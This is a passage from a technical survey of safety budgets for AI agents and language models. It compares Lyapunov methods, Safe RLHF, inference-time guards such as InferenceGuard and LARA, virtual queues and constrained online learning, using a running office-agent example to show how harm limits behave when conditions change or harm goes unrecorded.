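"Lyapunov-based" safe reinforcement learning often doesn't use virtual queues. *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018) uses a Lyapunov function to check whether a policy is safe. Chow and colleagues object that training with a multiplier makes a policy safe only in the long run and gives little assurance about the policies produced during training.

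Their function, *L*, gives each state a limit on the expected harm from that state until the end of the task. Its value at the start can't exceed the total budget. In every state, the policy also has to satisfy

expected harm now + expected *L* of the next state ≤ *L* of the current state

Adding this up over the whole task shows that the expected total harm is at most *L* at the start, and so within budget. Each check covers only one step, but *L* accounts for later consequences. Suppose the contractor's job has a budget of 0.05 points, and *L* is 0.05 at the start, 0.1 once the folder is open and 0.02 if it stays closed. Sharing the folder gives 0.001 + 0.1 = 0.101, which is more than the 0.05 allowed. Sending the file gives 0.002 + 0.02 = 0.022, so the agent can send it.

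A suitable *L* is hard to find. Chow and colleagues start with a policy that already meets the budget, calculate its expected harm from each state, and add as much of the unused budget as the conditions allow. An office could start with a policy of referring every task. Policies that pass the check are safe both during and after training, as long as the estimates are right. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) extends the method to robots with continuous movements, with the same exception for estimation errors.

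*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) lists this work alongside methods that keep physical systems such as pendulums and drones stable. In all of these, the Lyapunov function depends on the system's current state. A virtual queue's function instead summarizes past excess, and the agent can let it rise if the gain in value is large enough. If the office agent mistakenly sends a file to the wrong client, its queue rises and it becomes more careful, but *L* stays the same unless the state includes a record of what happened.

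## Safety budgets in language models

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A developer can therefore count harm per token, per response, per conversation or over everything the model does after release. Most published methods count harm over a single response at most, and they usually control it with a multiplier or a countdown, not a virtual queue.

### Safe RLHF

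Developers often train chat models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and further training pushes the language model toward responses with a high predicted reward. But a single reward mixes helpfulness with harmlessness, and the two can conflict, as when a model refuses a request and the refusal is usually safe but often useless.

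*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separated helpfulness from harmlessness. Crowdworkers ranked responses separately for each, and labeled a response as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. The reward model learned from the helpfulness rankings. The cost model learned from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels, and it tends to give harmful responses a positive cost and harmless ones a negative cost.

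The first version of the limit required every response to have a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning can't easily ensure this for all possible responses, so the revised limit applies to the average cost, with an adjustable safety margin. During training, a multiplier enforces this limit using a moving average of the cost.

A limit on the average cost is especially weak here because costs can be negative. If nine responses each have a cost of −2 and the tenth has a cost of 15, the average is −0.3, which meets a limit of zero even though one response in ten is very harmful.

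Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a small open model, in three rounds. On their test prompts, the share of harmful responses fell from 53.08 to 2.45 percent, and people also rated the final model as more helpful. These gains can't be attributed to the multiplier alone, because from the second round on, researchers also attacked the model and added the prompts that exposed weaknesses. In a separate comparison that better isolates the multiplier's effect, seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100, all gave a worse combination of helpfulness and harmlessness than the adjustable multiplier.

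The multiplier operates only during training. After release, the model has no record of the harm it has caused, so a week with more harm than usual doesn't make its later responses more cautious.

### Alternating updates

Researchers later looked for more reliable ways to find the right multiplier. RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model, and with this penalty, a formula gives the ideal policy for any multiplier. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) uses this formula to calculate the best multiplier first, so a developer needs to train the model only once. However, a real neural network may not match the ideal policy, in which case the calculated multiplier may be slightly wrong for the trained model.

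*Alignment of large language models with constrained learning* (2025) addresses this gap with a method called CAID, which repeats two steps:

1. Keep the multiplier fixed and train the model to maximize reward plus the multiplier times its safety score.
2. Measure the safety of the trained model and adjust the multiplier accordingly.

The second step measures the real model, so the multiplier can correct for what the network failed to learn. The paper proves that this approach can find the best policy within the limit, up to an error that depends on how closely the network can match the ideal policy. In tests at safety thresholds from 3 to 9, alternating updates did better than the one-shot method. Another test used two constraints at once.

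The penalty for moving away from the original model also prevents abrupt switches like the office learner's, but the trained models can still differ in safety. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) alternates in a similar way but trains directly on people's preferences, and it picks the model to release at random from those it has trained. Suppose two of ten models each have an average cost of 30 and the other eight each have 5. The average over all ten is 10, which meets a limit of 10, but the developer has a one in five chance of releasing a model at three times the limit.

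*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) instead focuses on a guarantee for the final model, which is closer to what a developer needs. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty.

### InferenceGuard: a budget for one response

All of these methods change the model's weights, which is expensive, and a new safety limit means training again. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, leave the weights alone and control how the model generates text. Their system, InferenceGuard, extends the approach of *Saute RL*, which put the remaining safety budget into the agent's state:

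1. Each response starts with a budget, *d*. The state consists of the prompt, the tokens so far and the remaining budget.
2. A cost model assigns a cost of zero or more to each new token, and the system subtracts it from the budget.
3. If the remaining budget reaches zero, the response receives an infinite penalty.

With a budget of 10 and token costs of 0, 4, 0 and 7, the remaining budget goes from 10 to 10, 6, 6 and −1. Harmless text after the fourth token can't restore it, because no token has a negative cost. (The full formula also divides the remaining budget by a discount factor after each token. A factor below 1 makes late costs count for less, and this example uses a factor of 1.)

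The safety proof relies on an infinite penalty for exhausting the budget. A policy with any chance of exhausting it has an infinite expected penalty, so if the best policy's expected penalty is finite, that policy stays within the budget with probability one, or "almost surely". This guarantee is much stronger than Safe RLHF's limit on average cost, but it requires that some policy can stay within the budget. "Safe" also means only that the given cost model assigns a low enough total, so a harmful statement that the cost model misses is counted as safe.

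A computer also has to use a large finite penalty in place of infinity, and the size of that penalty can change which policy is chosen. Suppose a riskier policy gains half a point of usefulness but has a 1 percent chance of exhausting the budget. A penalty of 10 lowers its expected score by only 0.1 points, so the risk is worth taking, but a penalty of 1,000 lowers it by 10 points, which outweighs the gain.

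InferenceGuard uses a critic, a small network that reads the language model's internal state and the remaining budget. The critic predicts whether the response will finish within budget and how useful it will be. The system samples several continuations, each a block of tokens, and gives the large penalty to any that the critic predicts will go over budget. It keeps the best of the others and repeats the process until the responses are complete. If it finds no safe continuation, it blocks the tokens that failed at each position and samples again.

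Ji and colleagues also tried adding the budget to methods that choose one token at a time. This didn't help, because the budget had no effect until it ran out, and by then the method couldn't recover.

InferenceGuard was tested on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with 3,400 test prompts, with a budget of 10 for each response. It kept 91.04 percent of responses within budget with Alpaca-7B, and all of them with Beaver-7B-v3, a model that had already gone through Safe RLHF. Several comparison methods used a multiplier during generation. Some had reasonable average costs, but none kept all their responses within budget, and they were overcautious on answers that were already safe.

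The Alpaca result means that about 305 of 3,400 responses went over budget. This is consistent with the "almost sure" theorem, which describes the best possible policy, because a limited search with an imperfect critic may not find that policy. A developer could close much of this gap by returning a standard refusal whenever the search fails, provided the cost model rates the refusal as within budget.

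These percentages also come from a cost model, so they don't measure how many responses a person would consider safe. They don't cover jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), which Ji and colleagues leave to future work.

### Prices and risk scores during generation

A multiplier can also work during generation without any retraining. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) puts such a price on each step, but notes that solving for the exact price step by step would take too much computing while a user waits. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, avoid this by finding one price in advance. Their method, LARA, then scores every response as

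reward − λ × cost

To find λ, LARA samples several responses from the unchanged model for each prompt in a small set. It weights each response by exp((reward − λ × cost)/β), where a larger β keeps the weights closer to the original model's probabilities. The weighted average cost never increases as λ rises, so a simple search finds the λ at which this average equals the limit.

Suppose a model is equally likely to give a bold answer, with a reward of 4 and a cost of 5, or a cautious one, with a reward of 1 and no cost. Let β be 1 and the limit on average cost be 1. When λ is 0, the bold answer gets 95 percent of the weight and the average cost is 4.8. When λ is about 0.88, the bold answer's weight falls to 20 percent and the average cost falls to the limit of 1.

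Chittepu and colleagues apply λ mainly to best-of-*N*, which generates *N* complete responses and returns the one with the highest score. The link between λ and average cost holds only approximately for this method, although they say it carries over, because best-of-*N* doesn't choose responses in proportion to their weights. In the example, it returns the bold answer only if all *N* responses are bold, so the average cost is 1.25 with two responses, which is over the limit, and 0.31 with four, which is well under it.

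The approximation worked well in tests on two small open models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B. Setting the penalty weight below its calibrated value exceeded the safety budget, while setting it higher reduced helpfulness unnecessarily. On 1,024 prompts from the BeaverTails dataset, best-of-*N* with the calibrated weight had the best tradeoff between helpfulness and safety of any method that left the Llama model's own weights unchanged. Safe RLHF still did better overall, so saving on training meant some loss of quality.

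A second evaluation, in which GPT-4o-mini rated the Llama responses, was less encouraging because the best-of-*N* scores barely changed with the price. Chittepu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o-mini's ratings barely distinguish helpfulness from harmlessness, since the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for specialized reward and cost models. That is plausible, but the price may also mostly affect a kind of harm that those ratings don't capture.

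LARA's penalty weight is only a rule of thumb for methods that choose token by token, because it is calculated from scores for complete responses, and how safe an unfinished response is depends on how it ends. The weight is also too low if real prompts are riskier than the calibration prompts. Chittepu and colleagues suggest repeating the calibration on resampled prompts and using one of the higher weights, though they don't prove that this is enough.

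In *Calibrating Inference Time Alignment with Sequence-level Risk Accumulation*, Tan, Dong and colleagues (2026) focus on jailbreaks. Their system, SEAT, compares alternative branches of a response and smooths risk signals over the whole sequence, so that one alarming token doesn't trigger a refusal. This should help when a medical answer mentions poison, for example. They report better results than eight other methods on four sets of attacks and two sets of neutral prompts.

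If a smoothed risk score behaves like an average, a response of 100 tokens with a risk of 0.02 each gets the same score as a response of 1,000 such tokens. A budget countdown would instead deduct 2 points for the first response and 20 for the second. The average seems better for judging what kind of response the model is writing, while the total is better when each token can add harm, as in a list of private addresses.

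Some methods don't track a safety budget. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) estimates, for each possible next token, the probability that the response will turn out safe, and blocks the token if that probability is below a threshold. A theorem in the paper limits how often this interferes with responses that would have been safe anyway. If 95 percent of the original model's responses to every prompt are safe, a threshold of 0.5 affects at most 5.3 percent of the safe responses, and a threshold of 0.2 affects at most 1.3 percent. This bound assumes the probabilities are exact. When they are estimated, the developer has to set the threshold using a separate sample of safe responses.

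### From one response to a deployment

A limit on each response allows harm to build up across responses. InferenceGuard's budget of 10 per response would allow a total cost of up to 34,000 over its 3,400 test prompts. According to *TRACE* (2026), the chance of at least one unsafe response in a conversation can be as high as the sum of the chances at each turn. In testing, 2.45 percent of the final Safe RLHF model's responses were harmful. If responses are independent, the chance of at least one harmful response in 100 at that rate is about 92 percent. Ordinary use should be safer, because many of the test prompts were designed to provoke harm.

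The system in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* tracks risk across a whole conversation. It combines signals from several turns into a score and intervenes when the score is high enough. But the score has a maximum, so it can't measure total harm, and it may reset when a user starts a new conversation.

Virtual queues that last for a whole deployment have been used with language models, but mostly to manage computing resources. *Argus* (Wu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that divides requests between small models on nearby servers and large models in the cloud. Each server has a limit on its average computing time and a queue with the same update rule as the office's harm counter. When a server's queue is long, the system is less likely to send it more work. The system has to predict the length of each response beforehand, because writing a story takes far longer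 than naming the capital of France. *Splitwise* uses its queue for a similar purpose.

| Method | What the account covers | Kind of account |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF and CAID | Training only | Multiplier |
| InferenceGuard | One response | Countdown |
| LARA | A set of calibration prompts | Multiplier, fixed before use |
| SEAT | One response | Smoothed risk score |
| Value-filtered decoding | Nothing | Threshold for each token |
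| Stateful guardrails | One conversation | Risk score |
| Argus | A whole deployment | Virtual queue for computing time |

There seem to be few, if any, published virtual queues that track the harm a deployed language model causes. The safety queues for satellite-assisted driving and the forgetting queues in continual learning are similar, but neither measures harm from a language model's answers.

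In principle, such a queue would be easy to add to a method like LARA. The developer would replace the fixed λ with *Q*/*V* and update *Q* after every response. In the earlier example, the bold answer scores higher while *Q*/*V* is below 0.6. With an allowance of 1 point per response, each bold answer raises the queue by 4 and each cautious one lowers it by 1, so the model would settle on one bold answer for every four cautious ones. This gives the same average of 1 point per response as LARA's calculation, but without calibration prompts. If prompts later became riskier, the queue would grow, raising *Q*/*V*, while LARA's λ would stay the same.

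The developer would first have to change how the cost model scores harmless responses. Safe RLHF gives them negative costs, so a harmless response that scored −4 would lower the queue by 5 points. Four of these would cancel a harmful response with a cost of 21 without repairing any of the harm. Counting every negative cost as zero would prevent this, because each harmless response would then lower the queue only by the 1-point allowance.

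## What happens when conditions change

When conditions become riskier, how quickly a queue responds and how much harm happens in the meantime depend mainly on *V*. Suppose the office's main supplier is taken over, and hundreds of similar-looking addresses and bank accounts enter the system. The risks of acting directly and of checking first both triple, but the allowance stays at 0.02 points per task.

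| Option | Value | Expected harm before | Expected harm after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act directly | 10 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Check first | 7 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Refer to a person | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Assume that the office learns the new figures at once, since stale estimates of harm are a separate problem. Acting directly is now best only while *Q* is below 25*V*, and checking is best from there up to 7*V*/0.03, or about 233*V*.

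With *V* at 1, the queue is near 75 when conditions change, so the agent stops acting directly and checks every task. But each check now adds 0.01 points to the queue instead of removing 0.01, and the agent makes no referrals until the queue reaches 233, about 15,800 tasks later. At 500 tasks a day, the agent causes one and a half times the permitted harm for about a month. It then makes two checks for every referral, which is the best mix the allowance now permits and gives an average value of 4.67.

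| *V* | Queue before | Queue after | Tasks until the first referral | Excess harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 233 | about 15,800 | 158 |
| 0.1 | 7.5 | 23.3 | about 1,580 | 15.8 |
| 0.01 | 0.75 | 2.33 | about 158 | 1.58 |

A milder change can cause more excess harm in total. If the risks rise by a factor of 2.1 instead of 3, a check has an expected harm of 0.021 points and adds only 0.001 to the queue. The agent doesn't refer anything until the queue reaches 333, about 258,000 tasks later, by which time the excess harm has reached 258 points. This is easy to overlook because the agent is only 5 percent over its allowance during that time.

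The agent also adjusts late when risks fall. Suppose the risks return to their old levels once the queue has reached 233. The agent then checks every task for another 15,800 tasks, until the queue is back at 75, and earns 7 points per task when it could earn 7.75. Over the whole episode, the cumulative violation is zero despite the month of excess harm.

The agent can recover only because it can refer tasks. If nobody is available to take them, the least harmful option is checking, which exceeds the allowance every time, so the queue rises by 0.01 with every task for as long as the agent runs. The agent still chooses the safest option it has, but the queue can only show that the agent is failing to meet the limit. Someone else has to stop the agent, find more staff or accept a higher allowance.

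### Why no method can match perfect hindsight

Changing conditions also make it harder to set a benchmark for the agent's usefulness. With i.i.d. tasks, the benchmark is the best fixed policy for the tasks' probabilities. Without fixed probabilities, a natural replacement is the fixed mix of actions that, in hindsight, would have earned the most while keeping average harm within the limit. Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu (2009) proved in *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints* that an agent can't always match this benchmark, even in the long run.

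Their counterexample has two actions and two kinds of step, and the agent chooses an action before it knows which kind of step it faces. Each cell in the table gives the action's value and its excess over the allowance on that kind of step. The average excess must be zero or less.

| Action | Calm step | Dangerous step |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | value 1, excess −1 | value 1, excess 1 |
| Cautious | value 0, excess −1 | value −1, excess −1 |

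If at most half of the steps are dangerous, an agent that is always bold meets the limit and earns 1 per step. If all of them are dangerous, it can be bold only half the time, and it earns zero on average. An adversary can exploit the difference:

1. Make every step dangerous until the agent's share of bold choices has fallen to three-quarters or less.
2. Add the same number of calm steps, then go back to 1.

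An agent that stays above 3/4 never sees another calm step, and its average excess stays above 1/2. An agent that drops to 3/4 or below falls behind on value instead. At the end of each cycle, exactly half of all steps have been dangerous, so the hindsight benchmark earns 1 per step. The agent has been bold on at most 7/8 of the steps and has earned at most 7/8 per step. This gap of at least 1/8 recurs in every cycle, however long the game lasts. The agent's earlier caution was necessary because the calm steps might never have come.

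Mannor and colleagues also found a value that an agent can always reach, provided that it could meet the limit if it knew the share of dangerous steps. This value is given by the highest convex curve that lies on or below the graph of the hindsight value against that share. With a single limit, no higher curve is attainable. In the example, the curve is a straight line from 1 to 0, so when half of the steps are dangerous, the agent can count on only ½, while the hindsight value is 1.

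The theorem still allows an agent to stay within its harm limit in a hostile environment, but the agent may have to give up some usefulness that, in hindsight, it could have provided without exceeding the limit.

### Planning only a short way ahead

The difficulty remains even if the agent, unlike the one in that game, sees each task before choosing. Suppose that acting on a task causes 0.04 points of expected harm, so the allowance of 0.02 covers half of the year's tasks. Acting is worth 5 points in the first half of the year and either 10 points or nothing in the second. With hindsight, the office would save its whole allowance for the second half if acting were worth 10 points then, and earn an average of 5 points per task over the year. If acting were worth nothing then, it would use the whole allowance by the end of June and average 2.5. No agent can do both, because the two years look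 the same until July.

An agent that acts on half the tasks throughout earns 3.75 in the good year and 1.25 in the bad one. A perfectly informed planner could earn no more if it had to meet the allowance in each half of the year separately. Neely (2010), in *Universal Scheduling for Networks with Arbitrary Traffic, Channels, and Mobility*, uses this weaker planner as the benchmark. The planner knows the next *F* steps in full but has to meet every limit within each frame of *F* steps, so it can't carry unused allowance into the next frame.

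The drift-plus-penalty rule performs nearly as well as this planner on any sequence of conditions, without probabilistic assumptions. The proof resembles the one for i.i.d. tasks, except that it compares the agent with the planner over a whole frame. The planner's excesses within a frame add up to zero or less, so they would drop out of the inequality if the queue stayed constant. But the queue can change by a limited amount at each step, which adds an error that grows with the frame's length.

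If no option ever has an expected harm above 0.15 points, the formulas limit the office agent's loss to 0.00845 × *F*/*V* points of value per task. With *V* at 1, the agent is within 0.85 points per task of a planner that knows the next 100 tasks (*F* = 100). With *V* at 0.01, the bound is 85 points, which is useless when no option is worth more than 10. Lowering *V* does tighten the bound on harm, even when conditions change. After 100,000 tasks, average harm exceeds the budget by at most 0.014 points with *V* at 1 and 0.0015 with *V* at 0.01.

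Neely assumes that under every possible condition, at least one action meets all the limits immediately. He notes that in networks an "idle" action often does this, and in the office, referral does. The proof also works, with slightly different bounds, if the limits can be met only over each frame rather than immediately.

### Limits that become known after the choice

Online convex optimization drops the assumption that the agent sees the current conditions before acting. In each round, a learner picks a point from a convex set, such as the shares of tasks to handle directly, check and refer. It finds out the round's loss and limit only afterward, and an adversary may have chosen either. The learner can't avoid every violation because it doesn't know the limit beforehand, so the aim is to make both regret and total violation grow more slowly than the number of rounds, *T*.

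To get around the impossibility result, researchers weakened the benchmark to one fixed action that satisfies the limit in every round. They assume such an action exists. *Breaking the O(√T) Cumulative Constraint Violation Barrier while Achieving O(√T) Static Regret* (Balasundaram, Mahendran and Vaze, 2026) traces the progress since 2017, when Neely and Hao Yu applied drift-plus-penalty to this problem. Guo and colleagues removed the need for the Slater condition in 2022, and Abhishek Sinha and Rahul Vaze found a much simpler method in 2024. In all the results below, regret grows like √*T*. The last column ignores constants.

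| Method | Growth of violation | Requirements | Violation after a million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neely and Yu, 2017 | √*T* | Slater condition | 1,000 |
| Guo and colleagues, 2022 | *T*<sup>3/4</sup> | an optimization problem in every round | 32,000 |
| Sinha and Vaze, 2024 | √*T* log *T* | one gradient step per round | 14,000 |
| Balasundaram and colleagues, 2026 | *T*<sup>1/3</sup> | two-dimensional decisions | 100 |

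The newer bounds are on the hard cumulative violation, so they are stronger than they may appear from the first row. The 2024 method combines the current loss and the violation so far into a single function, then takes an ordinary gradient step. This resembles a virtual queue because past violation increases the penalty for further violation.

In the method behind the last row, the learner takes a gradient step after each round and then moves to the nearest point that satisfies every limit revealed so far. New limits can only shrink the set of permitted points. Balasundaram and colleagues show that whenever a new limit leaves the learner outside this set, the set loses a certain amount of area or perimeter. Both are finite at the start, so the total violation stays small. Many researchers had believed that, for decisions with two or more dimensions, violation had to grow like √*T* if regret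 did. Balasundaram and colleagues refute this for two dimensions and conjecture that the violation there doesn't grow at all. *Lower Bound on the Cumulative Constrained Violation for the OGD+Projection algorithm* (2026) looks for violation that the same method can't avoid.

If the risks in the office triple for one week and then return to normal, a learner that never forgets a limit keeps to mixes that would have been acceptable in that week. From then on, it earns about 4.67 points per task, when it could earn 7.75.

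The benchmark is just as cautious, so the loss doesn't show up in the regret. Liakopoulos, Destounis and colleagues (2019), in *Cautious regret minimization*, define a range of benchmarks between this one and full hindsight. Each "K-benchmark" is a fixed action that has to meet the budget over every window of *K* rounds. If *K* is 1, the action must meet the budget in every round, and if *K* is the whole period *T*, it is the hindsight benchmark, to which the impossibility result applies. They show that a learner can compete with the K-benchmark as long as *K* is small compared with *T*.

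These differences matter more than the exponents. Suppose that the office's risks triple exactly halfway through the agent's deployment:

| Benchmark | When it must meet the allowance | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed mix in hindsight | over the whole deployment | 7.00 |
| Planner with limited foresight | within each frame, with a new mix allowed every time | 6.21 |
| Best action that always complies | in every round | 4.67 |

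The first benchmark checks every task, which puts it under budget before the change and over budget after it. The last benchmark uses the mix of two checks and a referral from the first day onward. A learner with zero regret against the last benchmark might earn only 4.67 points per task, while the office agent with a small *V* earns close to 6.21. If referral is impossible, no action complies after the change, so the last benchmark doesn't exist and the theorems don't apply.

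Forecasts of the next loss and limit can reduce both regret and violation. In *An Optimistic Algorithm for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (2024), both grow roughly like the square root of the total prediction error instead of the square root of *T*, the number of rounds. If the errors add up to 100 over a million rounds, this gives about 10 instead of 1,000. With poor predictions, regret and violation grow no faster than the usual rate.

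An office rarely knows whether conditions are random or adversarial, so a method that handles both would be useful. *Optimal Anytime Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (2025) describes a 2022 method by Castiglioni and colleagues whose violation grows like *T*<sup>3/4</sup>. In the adversarial case, the method competes with only a fraction ρ/(1 + ρ) of the hindsight benchmark's reward, where ρ is the slack relative to the largest possible excess. For the office agent, ρ is 0.02/0.13, so the guarantee covers about 13 percent of the benchmark's reward. *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition* (2026) gives nearly optimal guarantees in both cases with a single framework, but its adversarial guarantee is again relative to the benchmark that complies in every round.

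A total violation that stops growing can still include a serious failure. Zhang and Mo (2026), in *Real-Time Hard Peak Age-of-Information Safety with No-Regret Learning*, make this point about sensor deadlines, where one late reading can trip a circuit breaker. Their scheduler has no violations in its model of the system, provided that it observes current conditions before acting and that a safe action exists at every step.

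### Learners in a changing environment

After a change, a reinforcement learner has to correct both the multiplier that sets how heavily it weighs harm and its learned estimates of what each action leads to. The learner described earlier adjusts its multiplier once per episode of 1,000 tasks, with a step size of 1. If its multiplier is 80 when the risks triple, it needs 16 episodes to pass 233, and it exceeds its limit by a total of 160 points during those episodes. These figures assume that it immediately finds the best policy for every new multiplier. A real learner would still be acting partly on what it had learned about the old environment.

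Calvo-Fullana and colleagues include the Lagrange multiplier in the state, which lets a trained policy react to changes in the multiplier without further training. But the policy has only been trained on a certain range of multipliers in a certain environment. If the office trained it on multipliers from 0 to 100, it could behave in any way at 233.

Theoretical work on changing environments usually limits the variation budget, which is the total change in rewards, costs and transition probabilities from one episode to the next. In 2023 Honghao Wei and others extended Triple-Q to this setting by adding periodic restarts. They measured regret against the best policy for each episode's conditions, a far more demanding benchmark than a fixed action, and proved that regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes and that the cumulative violation is zero.

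The result depends heavily on the variation budget, though. If the risks triple once in 10,000 episodes, they use up little of it. If they triple and recover every ten episodes, the total change grows in proportion to the number of episodes, and the bound on regret no longer rules out a constant loss per episode. The zero-violation guarantee is again cumulative, so later caution can offset the harmful stretch just after a change.

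### Adaptive conformal inference

A similar counter is popular in statistics, and it does work on every sequence. Conformal prediction turns a model's single guess into a range that should contain the truth at a chosen rate. For example, a model might predict a range for the correct amount of each invoice and be allowed to miss 10 percent of the time. The usual guarantee relies on new invoices resembling the old ones. In 2021, Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced adaptive conformal inference, which corrects the range after each result:

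next setting = current setting + γ × (target miss rate − miss)

The setting is the miss rate the method aims for when it builds the next range, and "miss" is 1 if the last range missed the truth and 0 otherwise. With a target of 0.1 and γ at 0.01, a miss lowers the setting by 0.009, which widens the next range. A hit raises it by 0.001, which narrows the next range slightly. The setting is therefore its starting value minus γ times the running count of misses in excess of the target rate. That count is a virtual queue without the floor at zero, and γ plays the role of 1/*V*.

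The guarantee holds because the setting can't drift away. Once it drops below zero, the range covers every possible amount and never misses, so the setting has to rise. Above 1, the range is empty and always misses, so the setting has to fall. Adding up the updates then shows that the actual miss rate is close to the target. After *T* predictions starting from a setting of 0.1, the two differ by at most (0.9 + γ)/(γ*T*). That limit is 0.009 after 10,000 invoices, even if a fraudster chose them all.

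Like referral in the office, an infinitely wide range is always available and never adds to the count, but it is useless. An agent with no harmless option has no equivalent, so the guarantee doesn't carry over to harm budgets in general.

A method can also achieve its long-run coverage while giving almost no useful information. If it gives an unlimited range for nine invoices in every ten and an empty range for the tenth, it is right exactly 90 percent of the time, but the office learns nothing from it. In a more realistic and probably more dangerous case, one invoice in ten comes from a new supplier, and the ranges are right for every old supplier and wrong for every new one. Coverage is again 90 percent. Similarly, an agent can meet its average harm budget while all of the harm falls on one group of clients or on the first weeks after each change.

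### Restarts, windows and change detection

After a change, it may make sense for the office to discard its old estimates of risk, but resetting the queue that counts harm leads to more excess harm. If the office sets the queue back to zero when the risks triple, with *V* at 1, the agent goes back to acting directly for about 190 tasks and then checks about 20,800 more before its first referral. It causes 233 points of excess harm after the change, compared with 158 without the reset. Raising the queue to 233 would avoid nearly all of the excess. Huang and Neely suggested this head start for a new system, and as before, guessing too high is safer than guessing too low.

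Either step requires the office to notice the change. If it learned the new risks only from actual mistakes, which count 50 points each, it would have to detect a rise in the mistake rate among checked tasks from 1 in 5,000 to 3 in 5,000. Suppose it raises an alarm after eight mistakes in 15,000 checks. Over such a period, the chance of a false alarm under the old risks is about 1 percent, and the chance of catching the change under the new ones is about 68 percent. So a fairly cautious alarm would often take at least as long as the queue's own response with *V* at 1, and a hundred times as long as its response with *V* at 0.01. Change detection works much better for frequent events, such as failed checks or corrected drafts, than for rare and serious ones.

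Estimating risks from a moving window of the latest tasks removes the need for an alarm. But a window of 5,000 checks contains one mistake on average under the old risks, and about 8 percent of such windows will contain three or more by chance. A longer window gives steadier estimates but takes longer to reflect a change.

Methods that give new experience less and less weight have the opposite weakness. *Adaptive Optimization for Stochastic Renewal Systems* tested a learner whose step size shrinks with every task. It learned quickly at first, but when the probabilities changed without warning after 10,000 tasks, its steps had become so small that it needed about 7,500 more tasks to get close to the new optimum. The later the change comes, the longer recovery takes, with no upper limit. Resetting the step size would solve this, but it requires knowing when to reset.

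The paper's own algorithm keeps its step size constant. In another simulation, a device had to earn as much reward as possible while keeping its average power use to at most one-third of a unit. After an unannounced change, the algorithm took about 2,000 tasks to settle, and it exceeded its power limit during that time. Its reward was also above the new long-run optimum, so anyone watching only the reward would have thought the change was going well. Putting more weight on power shortened the recovery without a noticeable loss of accuracy. An older drift-plus-penalty method, which used its average reward since the first task as a guide, never recovered.

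The accompanying theorem comes closest to what a harm budget needs. It applies to any block of tasks, on the order of 1/ε² or longer, in which the probabilities stay the same. If some policy can meet the limits with slack, the expected average violation over the block is at most proportional to ε, whatever happened before the block and even if nobody announces its start. This is possible because the ceiling on the queues limits how much of the past the agent carries into the block. Without a ceiling, the office agent that spent 100,000 tasks with nobody to refer to would have a queue of about 1,075. Once staff came back, it would refer more than 42,000 tasks in a row to clear it. Setting the ceiling properly requires a rough idea of the slack, though a ceiling that is too high does little damage in practice.

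Neely's 2026 paper extends the result to more general goals. It proves that over any block of at least 1/ε² tasks with constant probabilities, expected utility is within a constant times ε of the best possible for those probabilities. Again, the earlier history can be anything, and the algorithm doesn't need to know when the block began. Up to a constant, the required block length matches the best possible convergence time from a known start. With ε at 0.01, the block has to last at least 10,000 tasks, so the theorem gives no guarantee at that accuracy for an office whose conditions change every few thousand tasks. The result also depends on the virtual queues staying bounded, but the paper omits the proof of this and refers to an argument in earlier work.

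More importantly, the 2026 theorem has no limit on average harm. Harm can enter only as a negative reward in the utility function, where enough profit can outweigh it. The theorem's virtual queues keep the algorithm's running estimates of achievable rewards in line with the rewards it receives; they don't track a budget.

An office could approximate a limit through its choice of utility function. For example, it could subtract 500 points of value for each point by which average harm exceeds the allowance, and subtract nothing when harm is within the allowance. The theorem permits a function with this kind of kink. After the risks triple, an extra point of harm can add at most 233 points of value, so each point over the allowance lowers utility by at least 267 points. If the agent's expected utility is within 1 point per task of the best possible, its expected excess is at most 1/267, or about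 0.004 points per task. The office has to choose the penalty before it knows how much value an extra point of harm could add in the future, and a larger penalty makes the theorem's error terms larger. If tasks later became so valuable that an extra point of harm could add more than 500 points, the best policy under this utility function would be to exceed the allowance.

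## Measuring the harm that enters the account

The guarantees for a virtual queue apply only to recorded harm. In the earlier example, the office learned the new figures as soon as its risks tripled. If nobody had noticed the change, the true expected harm would be 0.15 points for a direct action and 0.03 for a check, but the agent would still use the old estimates of 0.05 and 0.01 to score its options and update its queue.

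The agent repeats a cycle of one direct action and three checks. By its estimates, each cycle causes 0.08 points of harm, which is exactly the allowance for four tasks, so the queue stays level. True average harm is (0.15 + 3 × 0.03)/4 = 0.06 points per task, three times the allowance.

At 500 tasks a day, the unrecorded excess is 20 points a day. When the estimates were correct and *V* was 1, the same change in risk caused a total excess of 158 points before the agent was back within its allowance. With stale estimates, the excess passes that total in eight days and keeps growing. A smaller *V* doesn't help, because the agent settles on the same mix.

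The bound on average harm therefore needs another term:

average true harm ≤ *b* + *Q*(*T*)/*T* + average unrecorded harm

If the queue stabilizes, *Q*(*T*)/*T* shrinks as the agent completes more tasks, but the last term stays at 0.04 as long as the estimates are wrong. A ledger that blocks irreversible actions has the same weakness, since a fleet of agents can exceed its budget through actions whose recorded harm is too low.

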